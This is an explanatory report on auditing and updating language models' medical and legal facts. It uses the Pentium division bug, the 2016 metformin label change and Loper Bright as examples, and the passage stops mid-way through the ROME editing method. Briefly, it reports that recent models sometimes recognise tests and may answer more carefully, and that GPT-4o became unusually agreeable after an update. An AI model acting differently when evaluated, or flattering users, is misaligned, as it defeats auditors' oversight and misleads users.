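# Auditing and updating what language models know in medicine and law

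## What an audit of a calculator shows, and what a language model lacks

Auditing a language model's factual knowledge means establishing, with evidence an outsider can check, which facts the model states correctly and whether a correction to a fact has worked. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text in reply to text. In medicine and law, a factual error can injure a patient or lose a case. The facts also change as drug regulators revise labels and courts overrule precedents, and a model trained before a change may keep giving the old answer.

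The electronic calculator is a useful comparison because people rely on its answers without repeating the sums, and engineers can explain what that reliance is based on. Arithmetic defines the right answer independently of the machine. When the answer has more digits than the machine can hold, a rounding rule sets the tolerance. Most computers follow IEEE 754, a technical standard dating from 1985. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under this standard, a machine should return the result it would get by computing with infinite precision and then rounding to the format in use. Each division therefore has a single right result, down to the last digit. The circuit also uses a few parts for an enormous number of sums, so a check on one part covers every sum that passes through it.

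### The Pentium division fault

Calculating machines do fail. In 1993 Intel released the Pentium processor, which used a faster method of division than its predecessor. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older machines gave the right one. The engineer Tim Coe, who did not own a Pentium, then predicted a much larger error and confirmed it on a shop's demonstration machine. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* reports that the Pentium returned 1.33373906 for Coe's example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, instead of 1.33382044. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. It later offered replacements to everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

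The chip divides one digit at a time, much as people do on paper. At each step it chooses a digit of the answer, subtracts that digit times the divisor from the remainder, and multiplies the result by four, because it works in base 4. The digits run from −2 to 2, and a negative digit can correct for an earlier digit that was slightly too large. To choose quickly, the chip uses the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor to look up the digit in a table of 2,048 entries. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) states that every choice must leave a new remainder no larger in size than 8/3 of the divisor, because later digits could not correct for a larger one.

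Five entries broke this condition by holding 0 where they should have held 2. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) illustrates the effect with a divisor close to 1.125 and a remainder close to 3. A correct chip subtracts twice the divisor, 2.25, and multiplies the remaining 0.75 by four, which gives 3 again, the most the condition allows. A faulty chip that read the bad entry subtracted nothing and carried 12 into the next step.

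Few divisions use the five faulty entries. Intel put the share of operand pairs that give an inaccurate result at 1.14 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion, and Microprocessor Report (1994) noted that this agreed with more than a trillion of Intel's test cases. But this figure holds only if every pair of numbers is equally likely to come up. When Pratt divided small whole numbers from which he had subtracted one millionth, he got a relative error of at least one in a million about once in every 400 divisions. Intel and IBM, which made a competing processor, disagreed about what people calculate, so Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the fault once in 27,000 years, while IBM suggested that it could affect customers every few days.

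A definition of the right answer allows a stronger test than sampling. Bryant (1996), in *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, modelled one step of the division as a circuit of about 1,100 logic gates. A program then checked Edelman's condition and the step's arithmetic for every permitted input at once, using logical formulas instead of trying numbers. The check succeeded with the right table and failed when the five entries were changed from 2 to 0. Each run took about ten minutes. Checking one step is enough for the digits of the quotient, because each correct step leaves a remainder within the permitted range for the next. Bryant worked from Coe's reconstruction of the divider, not Intel's drawings, and left out the handling of exponents and rounding, so the proof covered only the faulty part of the chip.

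The same definition can be used to check a repair. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip under a microscope, found that Intel had filled in the five entries and also put a 2 in every unused cell of the table. Bryant's program could also compute which digits each cell may hold, and 2 is allowed in all of those cells, so the larger change did no harm. MathWorks, whose MATLAB software depends on accurate division, helped develop a repair for people who kept their faulty chips. All the divisors at risk fall within five of 256 intervals, which a program can recognise from eight bits. When a divisor falls in one of them, the program multiplies both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged and moves the divisor out of the risky intervals.

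Engineers usually try to test every part of a design that inputs can reach. Pratt warned that if they wrongly believe inputs cannot reach five entries of a table, they will not test those entries, and a proof checked by hand may only make them more confident in the mistake.

### How a language model comes to state a fact

A language model works on text in pieces, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for each piece that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, and on another run it may pick differently. When someone asks at what level of kidney function a drug becomes unsafe, the model answers "30" if it gives "30" a higher probability than the alternatives at that point in the sentence. It does not have to consult a table of drugs. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications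 of the ACM, reports that just reordering the items in a question can change the answer, sometimes to one that is badly wrong.

The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. A training program gives the model a great deal of text, compares its predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. The model learns facts as a by-product. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added invented facts to the training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability a little, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Training on varied wordings of a fact also made a model much better at recalling it.

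Repetition in the training data helps a model recall a fact but does not guarantee that it will. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with a billion weights after every 20,000 steps of training. The model recalled common facts better than rare ones overall, but it kept learning and forgetting facts until training ended, and some of the facts it forgot had appeared more than a thousand times between one test and the next. A drug limit that stood in thousands of documents for twenty years therefore has an advantage over a replacement that appears in a few hundred recent ones, and training gives no special weight to a document's date.

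In a conventional program, a programmer might be able to find the line that sets the dose limit and change it. When a language model makes a mistake, its developers do not know which of its billions of weights to adjust, as the researcher Eric Mitchell explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023). Later work suggests that a fact may not have a single location in the model.

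Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 simple facts, such as the capital of a country or the instrument that a musician plays. They put each fact to a model in six formats, among them open questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and judging a statement true or false. If all formats drew on one store, a model that had learned a fact in one format should have it in every other format it could already handle. Checking this at 105 points in the training of a model with 7 billion weights, they found that the prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 cases. For a model with 32 billion weights it failed in 50.3%. (Under a stricter test of what counts as knowing a fact, the larger model's figure fell to 33.5%, on fewer cases.)

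They then looked inside four finished models for the parts each answer depended on. In a representative set of results, on countries' official languages, they switched off the parts tied to one fact in one format. Accuracy on that question fell by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by 8% or less. These are modest models and everyday facts, and the separation was uneven. Facts that a model could already produce in its own words usually carried over to the other formats, but facts it could only recognise often did not. Still, someone who repairs the weights behind "What is the limit?" can't be sure that the model will also answer "True or false: the limit is 30" correctly.

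The Pentium is somewhat like a language model here. Its designers had compressed the table into 112 rows of transistors, and a single row could fill 64 cells, so no particular transistors corresponded to the five bad entries. The microscope analysis still recovered all 2,048 entries from the pattern, and anyone can compare them with the definition. The developer of a language model can also read every weight, but has no way to turn the weights into a complete list of what the model will output, and no definition of correct weights to compare them with.

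Developers commonly give a finished model new information through fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews studies that found models learn new facts slowly this way and may start to invent others, and that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". In retrieval, a search program finds documents or records and gives them to the model with the question, without changing the model's weights. This helps only if the search finds the right passage, which is not guaranteed when several stored items are very similar, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

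### Seven requirements

The Pentium case shows what people could establish about a faulty calculating machine, which suggests what to require of a language model. The list below is this report's own and has no official standing. Reference, Coverage and Repeatability apply to a system as it stands, and the other four items apply to a correction.

| Requirement | What someone must be able to show | In the Pentium case |
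|---|---|---|
| Reference | A dated, authoritative statement of the right answer exists outside the model | Arithmetic and the IEEE 754 rounding rule |
| Coverage | The tests support a stated claim about questions that nobody asked | Bryant's check of one step for all permitted inputs |
| Repeatability | The same version gives the same answer to the same input | A pair of numbers that triggers the fault does so every time |
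| Uptake | After a correction, the model gives the new fact however a user asks | Every division uses the same table |
| Consequence | Answers that depend on the corrected fact change as they should | Any calculation that contains a division picks up the repaired result |
| Containment | Answers that do not depend on the corrected fact stay as they were | The cells that Intel filled unnecessarily affect no quotient |
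| Record | One can show what changed, when and on whose authority, and can undo it | Patchy: public accounts of the cause and the repair conflict |

Repeatability did much to settle the Pentium affair. Anyone with a spreadsheet could reproduce Coe's division, and Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, thought that was why the outcry was so great. Some early Intel 386 processors had a multiplication fault that appeared only under particular conditions of temperature, voltage and frequency, which made it much harder to demonstrate to a manufacturer.

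Uptake and Consequence require no extra work from the chip's designers, because every program that uses the division instruction relies on the same table. The results of Elhelo and colleagues are a reason to expect more work with a language model, where each way of asking a question may need its own check.

Even the Pentium did poorly on Record. Intel discovered the fault in its own testing in May 1994 and revised the circuit without telling customers. It blamed a script that had dropped entries while copying the table. But the microscope analysis found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and their pattern suggests a mathematical mistake in drawing the table's boundary. Newspapers reported that Intel had repaired the chip by adding transistors, but it had removed hundreds.

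### Which questions have a fixed answer

The comparison with a calculator is most doubtful for the reference requirement. Unlike the answer to seven times eight, answers in medicine and law depend on the date and the country, and experts dispute many of them. Two changes in the United States, used as examples from here on, show how far a fixed answer applies.

One concerns metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes. In patients whose kidneys work badly it can raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The old labels judged kidney function by creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure in the blood, and Patient Care Online gives the level at which they advised against the drug as 1.5 milligrams per decilitre for men and 1.4 for women. On 8 April 2016 the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, required manufacturers to change this. The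 FDA (2016) replaced the creatinine limits with the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which also takes account of characteristics such as the patient's age and sex. In the usual units, millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface, the new rules are:

- Doctors should measure eGFR before treatment and at least once a year during it.
- Below 30, patients must not take the drug, and those already taking it must stop.
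- Between 30 and 45, doctors should not start it.
- If a patient already on the drug falls below 45, the doctor should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing.
- Patients between 30 and 60 should stop the drug at or before a scan that uses iodine-based contrast dye, as should some others, such as those with a history of heart failure. The doctor checks eGFR again 48 hours later, and treatment resumes if kidney function is stable.

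This correction requires more than replacing one number with another, because the limits now use a different quantity. Two patients with the same creatinine can now fall on different sides of a limit, and an eGFR of 40 leads to different advice for new and established patients.

The other example is a court ruling. Under a 1984 decision, *Chevron*, US courts had to defer to a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). On 28 June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* and told judges to use their independent judgment. Judges may still learn from an agency's view, and they must respect any authority that a statute validly delegates to the agency. The Court also left in place,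 as precedents, the earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron* to find particular agency actions lawful, including *Chevron*'s own holding on the Clean Air Act. A model that has learned only "*Chevron* is overruled" is likely to be wrong about the status of those decisions.

Both changes yield questions that an auditor can mark right or wrong against a dated official document. The auditor can ask what eGFR limit the FDA set in April 2016, whether the Supreme Court has overruled *Chevron*, and whether the Court disturbed the Clean Air Act holding. The FDA announced its requirement in April 2016, and a note it added a year later confirms that product labelling had been updated. For part of the time between, the FDA's notice and the leaflet in the box could disagree, so a question about "the label" has to name both the document and the date.

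Other questions about the same drug have no such document to check against. Silvio Inzucchi, a Yale physician who had petitioned for the change, told diaTribe's *Metformin is Safe for Over 1 Million More People* that he wished the FDA had also recommended halving the dose for patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45, as he had done for years. An auditor can check whether a model correctly reports the FDA's notice and Inzucchi's view, but has no reference answer for "What dose should this patient take?" The FDA noted that doctors often prescribed metformin outside the old label. Such questions call for judgment, so testing a model on them is more like examining a clinician than checking a calculation.

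The gap is wider in law. One reason the Supreme Court gave for abandoning *Chevron* was that judges could not agree on when a statute is ambiguous: "One judge might see ambiguity everywhere; another might never encounter it." The Court also insisted that every statute has a best meaning, which a court can find. Even if that is so, neither a lawyer advising a client nor an auditor can look up that meaning before the court has ruled.

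An auditor can cover more questions by naming the source in the question and asking what a particular authority said on a given date in a given country. This provides a Reference even where experts disagree, but the audit can certify only that the model repeats the authority accurately, and authorities can be wrong or late. Inzucchi expected the 2016 label change to make between 780,000 and 1.6 million more Americans eligible for metformin. A model that reproduced the previous label perfectly would have passed such an audit in 2015 while advising against the drug for those patients.

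## Testing what a model takes to be true

Once an auditor has a dated reference answer, they must decide what would show that a model takes it to be true. The simplest test, asking the question once and marking the reply, can mislead because a model may answer one wording correctly and another wrongly, or state a limit correctly and then fail to apply it when discussing a patient.

### Ways of holding a fact

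Philosophers disagree about what knowing something requires. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five of their definitions into conditions for a language model to meet. One of the strictest requires the model to be confident of a fact and everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. No finite test could establish this, because a fact has endless consequences. A more practical definition, based on the work of J. L. Austin, counts only the relevant consequences and requires only that the model probably gets them right. The paper also reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, in which the two groups preferred different definitions.

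An auditor can turn the practical definition into questions. For the metformin change of 2016, they might look like this:

| What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|
| State the fact | "Under the FDA's 2016 notice, below what eGFR must patients not take metformin?" |
| Recognise it, and reject its rivals | "True or false: the 2016 notice sets the limit at an eGFR of 30." "True or false: it sets the limit at a creatinine of 1.5." |
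| Keep to it under paraphrase | The same questions with a brand name for the drug, or with eGFR spelled out |
| Use it | "A patient on metformin now has an eGFR of 27. What does the 2016 notice require?" |

A model can pass the test in one row and fail the others. For example, Fierro and colleagues describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but completes the paraphrase "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. They also ask whether a model really knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. For metformin, the equivalent would be a model that recites the limit of 30 and then renews the prescription of a patient at 27.

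### Fill-in-the-blank tests

Early tests used a much looser standard. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced LAMA, which turns a recorded fact into a sentence with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first in a list of about 21,000.

BERT-large, the best model tested, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, and 24.3% on relations where several answers could be right. It scored 1.4% on a separate set of birth dates. Part of the 32.3% may come from favoring common answers, since a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 22%.

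Petroni and colleagues tested each type of fact with one hand-written sentence. They found that other sentences sometimes worked better, so they described their scores as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains. That suits a researcher who wants to find out what a model has absorbed. An auditor has the opposite worry, because a user who happens to choose a bad wording gets the wrong answer, even if a better one would have produced the right answer.

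Later researchers altered LAMA's sentences to see what the answers depended on. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes adding a negation to each statement and, in a separate test, putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A model that goes by the meaning of the sentence should change its answer when the statement is negated and ignore the misleading word. An auditor could use a misleading cue with metformin by mentioning the old creatinine limit before asking for the current rule.

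### Answers that go out of date

Unlike LAMA, whose facts were fixed, the DyKnow test in *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2025) covers facts that change. Its 130 questions are about who leads a country or an organisation and which team an athlete belongs to. The researchers put each question in three wordings to 24 models released between 2019 and 2024, and checked the replies against Wikidata on the day of the test. Wikidata also lists earlier office-holders and teams with their dates, so the researchers could separate outdated answers from answers that were never right.

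A fact counted as correct if any one of the three wordings produced the current answer. The last column of the table shows how often a model's answers to the different wordings agreed, right or wrong.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Never right | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 26% | 42% | 32% | 11% |
| ChatGPT (2022) | 57% | 35% | 8% | 98% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 13% | 7% | 94% |
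| Llama-3 (2024) | 57% | 36% | 7% | 25% |
| Llama-3 Instruct (2024) | 76% | 14% | 10% | 84% |

ChatGPT gave nearly the same answers however the researchers phrased the question, yet more than a third of its answers were out of date, a problem that testing with paraphrases alone would have missed. The version of Llama-3 not trained to follow instructions had the same score for current answers, 57%, but rarely gave consistent answers. Because one current answer in three attempts counted as a success, its users would have seen wrong answers considerably more often than that score suggests. These models are old now, and Mousavi and colleagues deliberately chose famous people, large companies and rich countries, on which models have had the most training text. They warn that results for obscure subjects may differ substantially.

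*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) describes a comparable test in medicine. The Cochrane Collaboration publishes systematic reviews, which pool the available studies on a clinical question, and it revises many of them as new evidence arrives. The paper identifies 512 questions on which a later Cochrane review reached a different verdict from an earlier one. For instance, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and a 2019 review found that they may reduce the risk slightly. Eight models had to label each question as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and they gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of the questions.

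A model that picked among the three labels at random would choose the outdated one a third of the time, so that range is limited evidence that old findings persist. Two other results in the study are better evidence. The models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Vladika and colleagues also counted how often the reviews' titles appeared in the public training text of one model, and the titles of older reviews appeared more often.

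### Stating a fact and recognising it

*The Future of Facts* tracked the difference between stating a fact and recognising it during the training of eight models of 3 to 14 billion weights. To control what the models had seen, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and wrote ten sentences expressing each one. They fine-tuned the models on these sentences alone. As training went on, they asked each model to supply the answer, judge the right answer and judge a wrong one.

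The models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

In the last phase, the researchers rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued the fine-tuning. The models switched to the new answer on open questions and almost stopped giving the old one. But they still said yes when asked whether the old answer was correct, and also said yes to the new one. *The Future of Facts* calls this a "multi-verse" state. A model in that state would give the new metformin limit to a doctor who asked for it, but would also say yes if asked whether the old creatinine limit still applied. An auditor who asked only open questions would record the update as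 a success.

The new sentences in the experiment never said that the old answer was wrong, which limits how far the result carries over. Real updates often don't say so either. A revised drug label, for example, may give the new limit without mentioning the old one. But in *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court said outright that *Chevron* is overruled, and the researchers did not test whether training on such statements would remove the old belief.

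They also looked for the same gap in commercial models from OpenAI and Google, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If these judgements are independent, the model would accept both the correct score and a wrong one for about 10% of games (0.80 × 0.12). More time to reason did not noticeably help the models state the facts.

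Pop charts, which change every week, came closest to a natural update. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. This is a milder problem than the one in the fine-tuning experiment, because each chart remains true of its own week. But it suggests that commercial models can confuse successive values of the same quantity, the kind of error that a question about "the limit in 2015" would expose.

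### What a clean test run supports

However carefully an auditor words the questions, there will be far more questions than anyone can ask. Suppose that the auditor draws *n* questions at random and the model answers all of them correctly. If the model's true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

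(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If all 3,000 answers are correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A single error among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million correct answers and no errors.

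A low bound on the error rate can mean little for a particular patient, as drug interactions show. A list of 2,000 drugs contains 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 pairs. A sample of 3,000 pairs covers 0.15% of them, and with an error rate of 0.1% the model would be wrong about roughly 2,000. The bound applies to the list as a whole, so a pharmacist who asks about warfarin and a new antibiotic can't tell whether that pair is among the 2,000.

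Nobody can check the facts in a language model the way Bryant checked the Pentium. If a model answers correctly about one pair of drugs, an auditor may have more confidence in its answers about similar pairs, but has no rule for working out how much more.

The arithmetic also depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet, such as the questions being independent. If 3,000 questions test 300 facts in ten wordings each, and a model that gets one wording right tends to get all ten right, the effective sample size is closer to 300 than to 3,000, and the bound is closer to 1%.

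The marking must also be more accurate than the claim it supports. Vladika and colleagues took their 512 questions from a larger set of 16,501, which a language model had labelled from the text of the reviews. When two people checked 100 of the items, they found 92% of the labels correct. That may be adequate for ranking models, but a test with 8% wrong labels cannot show that a model errs less than once in a thousand answers. (The two annotators checked and corrected all 512 labels in the smaller set by hand.)

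The test questions must also resemble the ones users will ask. Suppose a model errs on 0.05% of questions about common drugs and 5% of questions about rare ones. If rare drugs make up 1% of the questions, the overall error rate is about 0.1%. If a hospital for rare diseases adopts the system and that share rises to 10%, the error rate rises to about 0.55%, even though the model hasn't changed. Intel and IBM had the same disagreement about the Pentium's division flaw, over which numbers people divide. An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting results separately for each kind of question and periodically comparing the test with a log of what users ask. New drugs remain difficult because the old test contains no questions about them.

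Publishing a test can make it less reliable. Developers collect training text from the web, so a public test may end up in the next model's training data, and the model can then reproduce the answers from memory. Researchers call this contamination. The model may do better on the test questions than on others about the same drug labels, so the test is no longer a representative sample. Training on the labels themselves is not a problem, because the model should learn the answers from them. Mousavi and colleagues reduce the risk of contamination by looking up the correct answers again for each test. An auditor can also keep the questions secret or write new ones for each audit.

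A model may recognise that it is being tested even if the test is secret. *The Future of Facts* notes that recent commercial models sometimes do, including in the paper's own experiments. If a model answers more carefully when it recognises a test, good results overstate how well it will serve ordinary users. Phrasing test questions like real queries should help, though it is hard to be sure that it has worked.

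### Why the same question can get different answers

All of this assumes that a correct answer today will be correct tomorrow. Developers can turn off the random choice between pieces of text by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable one. Yet commercial services still vary at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the way computers add numbers:

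1. To score the candidates for the next piece of text, the model adds up long lists of numbers.
2. The computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
3. A server handles several users' requests at once, in a batch, because this is faster. When the batch is large, each core of the processor can add up a whole list by itself. When it is small, some cores would stand idle, so the program may split each list between cores and then add the partial sums. The order of the additions changes.
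4. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so a question can get slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.
5. The difference usually has no effect. But if two candidates are almost level, it can put the other one first. The program adds that piece to the text, and the rest of the answer continues from there.

The IEEE 754 standard does not prevent this because it specifies the result of each addition but leaves the order to the programmer. Totals can therefore differ even when every addition is correct. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab shuffled eight numbers whose true sum is zero and got 102 different totals.

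Thinking Machines Lab names varying batch sizes, the number of requests a server processes together, as the largest source of the variation. Engineers often blame cores that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab argues that the programs that run language models rarely let that order affect a sum. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave identical results down to the last bit. A server would also repeat its results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what other users send. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used program for serving models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source.

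Hardware and number formats can also change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that answers can change with the number and version of the processors. The effect was strongest in models that write out long reasoning before they reply, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. Du (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats. Whether the next piece of text changed depended mainly on how close the top two candidates were, not on how much rounding error had built up in earlier layers.

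Rounding differences matter for facts that have changed. If a model gives the old limit and the new one nearly the same probability, such a difference may decide which one a doctor sees. A single correct reply is therefore weak evidence, so an auditor who cannot control the server should ask the question several times, at different hours.

### Making the answers repeat

The remedy, called batch-invariant inference, is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the laboratory got 80 distinct answers in 1,000 runs before the change and one answer after it. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that two common serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have begun to offer such a mode.

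Deterministic inference is slower because the program can no longer choose the fastest way to add for each batch size. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% in how much text SGLang produces per second with Llama-3 models. A single matrix multiplication can slow down far more, and *CoRun* (2026) measured one that took 36.2 times as long. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) observed that developers used deterministic inference largely for debugging and verification, and suggested that the slowdown might be the reason.

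Engineers have since looked for faster methods. Most of the usual routines give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* therefore pads small batches to a fixed size and keeps the fast routines. *LLM-42* generates text with the fast routines and checks all of it against a deterministic version. *MarginGate* checks only the steps where the leading candidates are close. These made up 18.56% of steps for one model with 8 billion weights and 49.5% for another of similar size that had more near-ties. Both models still produced deterministic output.

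A hospital that runs its own model can choose to accept this trade-off, at least for an audit. A customer of a commercial service depends on what the provider offers. Batch-invariant routines remove the influence of other users' requests, but a new processor or software version may still change the result. They also don't make answers correct or consistent across different wordings of a question. They do let an auditor report a failure that someone else can reproduce, as with the Pentium, and they give some assurance that a changed answer reflects a change in the system.

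### Which version answered

Providers also change their systems. In April 2025 users noticed that GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to a training update, which it withdrew within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the model kept the same name, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

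*The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* recounts how Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. They found that some results had improved and others had worsened. In one task, the newer models' code seemed to run less often, but it did better once the researchers had corrected superficial formatting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that public discussion of the study confused what a model can do with how it behaves. A different answer to one prompt does not show that the model has lost an ability.

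The objection is sound, and it limits what anyone should infer from a failed retest. But a hospital may still have a problem, because a program that looks for a number in the model's answer may fail when the format changes, even if the model "knows" as much as before. In an audit of a system in use, changed behaviour is reason enough to test again, but not to say that the model has become worse.

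Providers' main answer to unannounced updates is version pinning, which lets a customer request a dated version by name. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* reports that Anthropic describes its model names as fixed snapshots, while Google distinguishes stable names from a "latest" name that moves to new releases. OpenAI publishes notice periods for versions it plans to withdraw and advises customers to test the replacement first. Pinning prevents planned updates from arriving unannounced, but only until the provider retires the version.

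A pinned name also doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same. Replies depend on the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools, software and hardware, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name. Ristea and Mavroudis tried to track such changes using a code that OpenAI attached to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they collected the codes from 69,600 replies, 11,600 for each of six model names, using the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed for the random choices. Each name had at least 37 different codes, and one had 223. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies.

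OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code means, so the variation does not prove that the weights changed. Routine differences between machines might explain much of it. Ristea and Mavroudis do show that a customer cannot use the code to confirm that today's system is the one an auditor tested. OpenAI has deprecated the code and left it out of its newer interface.

The usual way to detect changes to software is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file that will be different if anyone alters the file. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can record the hash of the weights and compare it later, but a customer of a remote service never sees the file. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a substitute called attestation, in which the provider runs the model inside a protected part of the hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the weights and settings.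 The customer can check the signature without seeing the weights. The provider has to cooperate and set the system up honestly, and the infrastructure for managing the keys at commercial scale does not yet exist.

Outsiders can also try to identify a model from its replies. One reason to do so is that an earlier audit, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that a third of the Llama services it checked deviated from the published version of the model, whose weights are public. Comparing answers directly does not work well, because honest services also vary. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by first estimating the ordinary variation between legitimate set-ups and then counting unusual replies beyond it. It could detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a different model, using a few hundred requests costing a few cents. It also met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest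 services tested.

Tests of this kind generally need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does, but customers have no such copy when the model's weights are secret. A dishonest provider might also recognise the auditor's questions and send them to the genuine model. And a method built to detect a different model may miss a small change to the same one. If a provider changed only one drug limit, a few hundred general questions would probably not reveal it.

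## Correcting a fact by changing the model's weights

A hospital that finds its model still giving metformin's old creatinine limit can wait for the developer's next version or try to correct the model it has. Knowledge editing methods change a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. An engineer works out which weights produce the wrong answer and replaces them. Published success rates often exceed 95%, but uptake, the requirement that a corrected model give the new fact however a user asks, is harder to meet than those rates suggest.

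### Finding where to edit

The most studied editing methods first locate the weights responsible for a fact and then change them. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every piece of text has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the information the model has computed about it so far. The layer adds to this vector the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier pieces, and the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each piece separately.

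Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of a model that matter for recalling a fact. They ran the model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that the model tended to lose the answer, Seattle. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If this brought back the answer, they counted that vector as important for recalling the fact.

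Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward networks had a much larger effect than attention. The researchers concluded that these networks retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes its name.

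### One edit, step by step

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats part of a feed-forward network as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is a vector that identifies a subject, and the value *v* is what the layer returns for it. The layer computes *v* = *Wk*, where *W* is a grid of weights. Every key passes through the same grid, so each weight contributes to many answers, unlike in the Pentium's table, where each entry had its own cell.

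To make the layer return a new value *v*₁ for the key *k*₁, ROME replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

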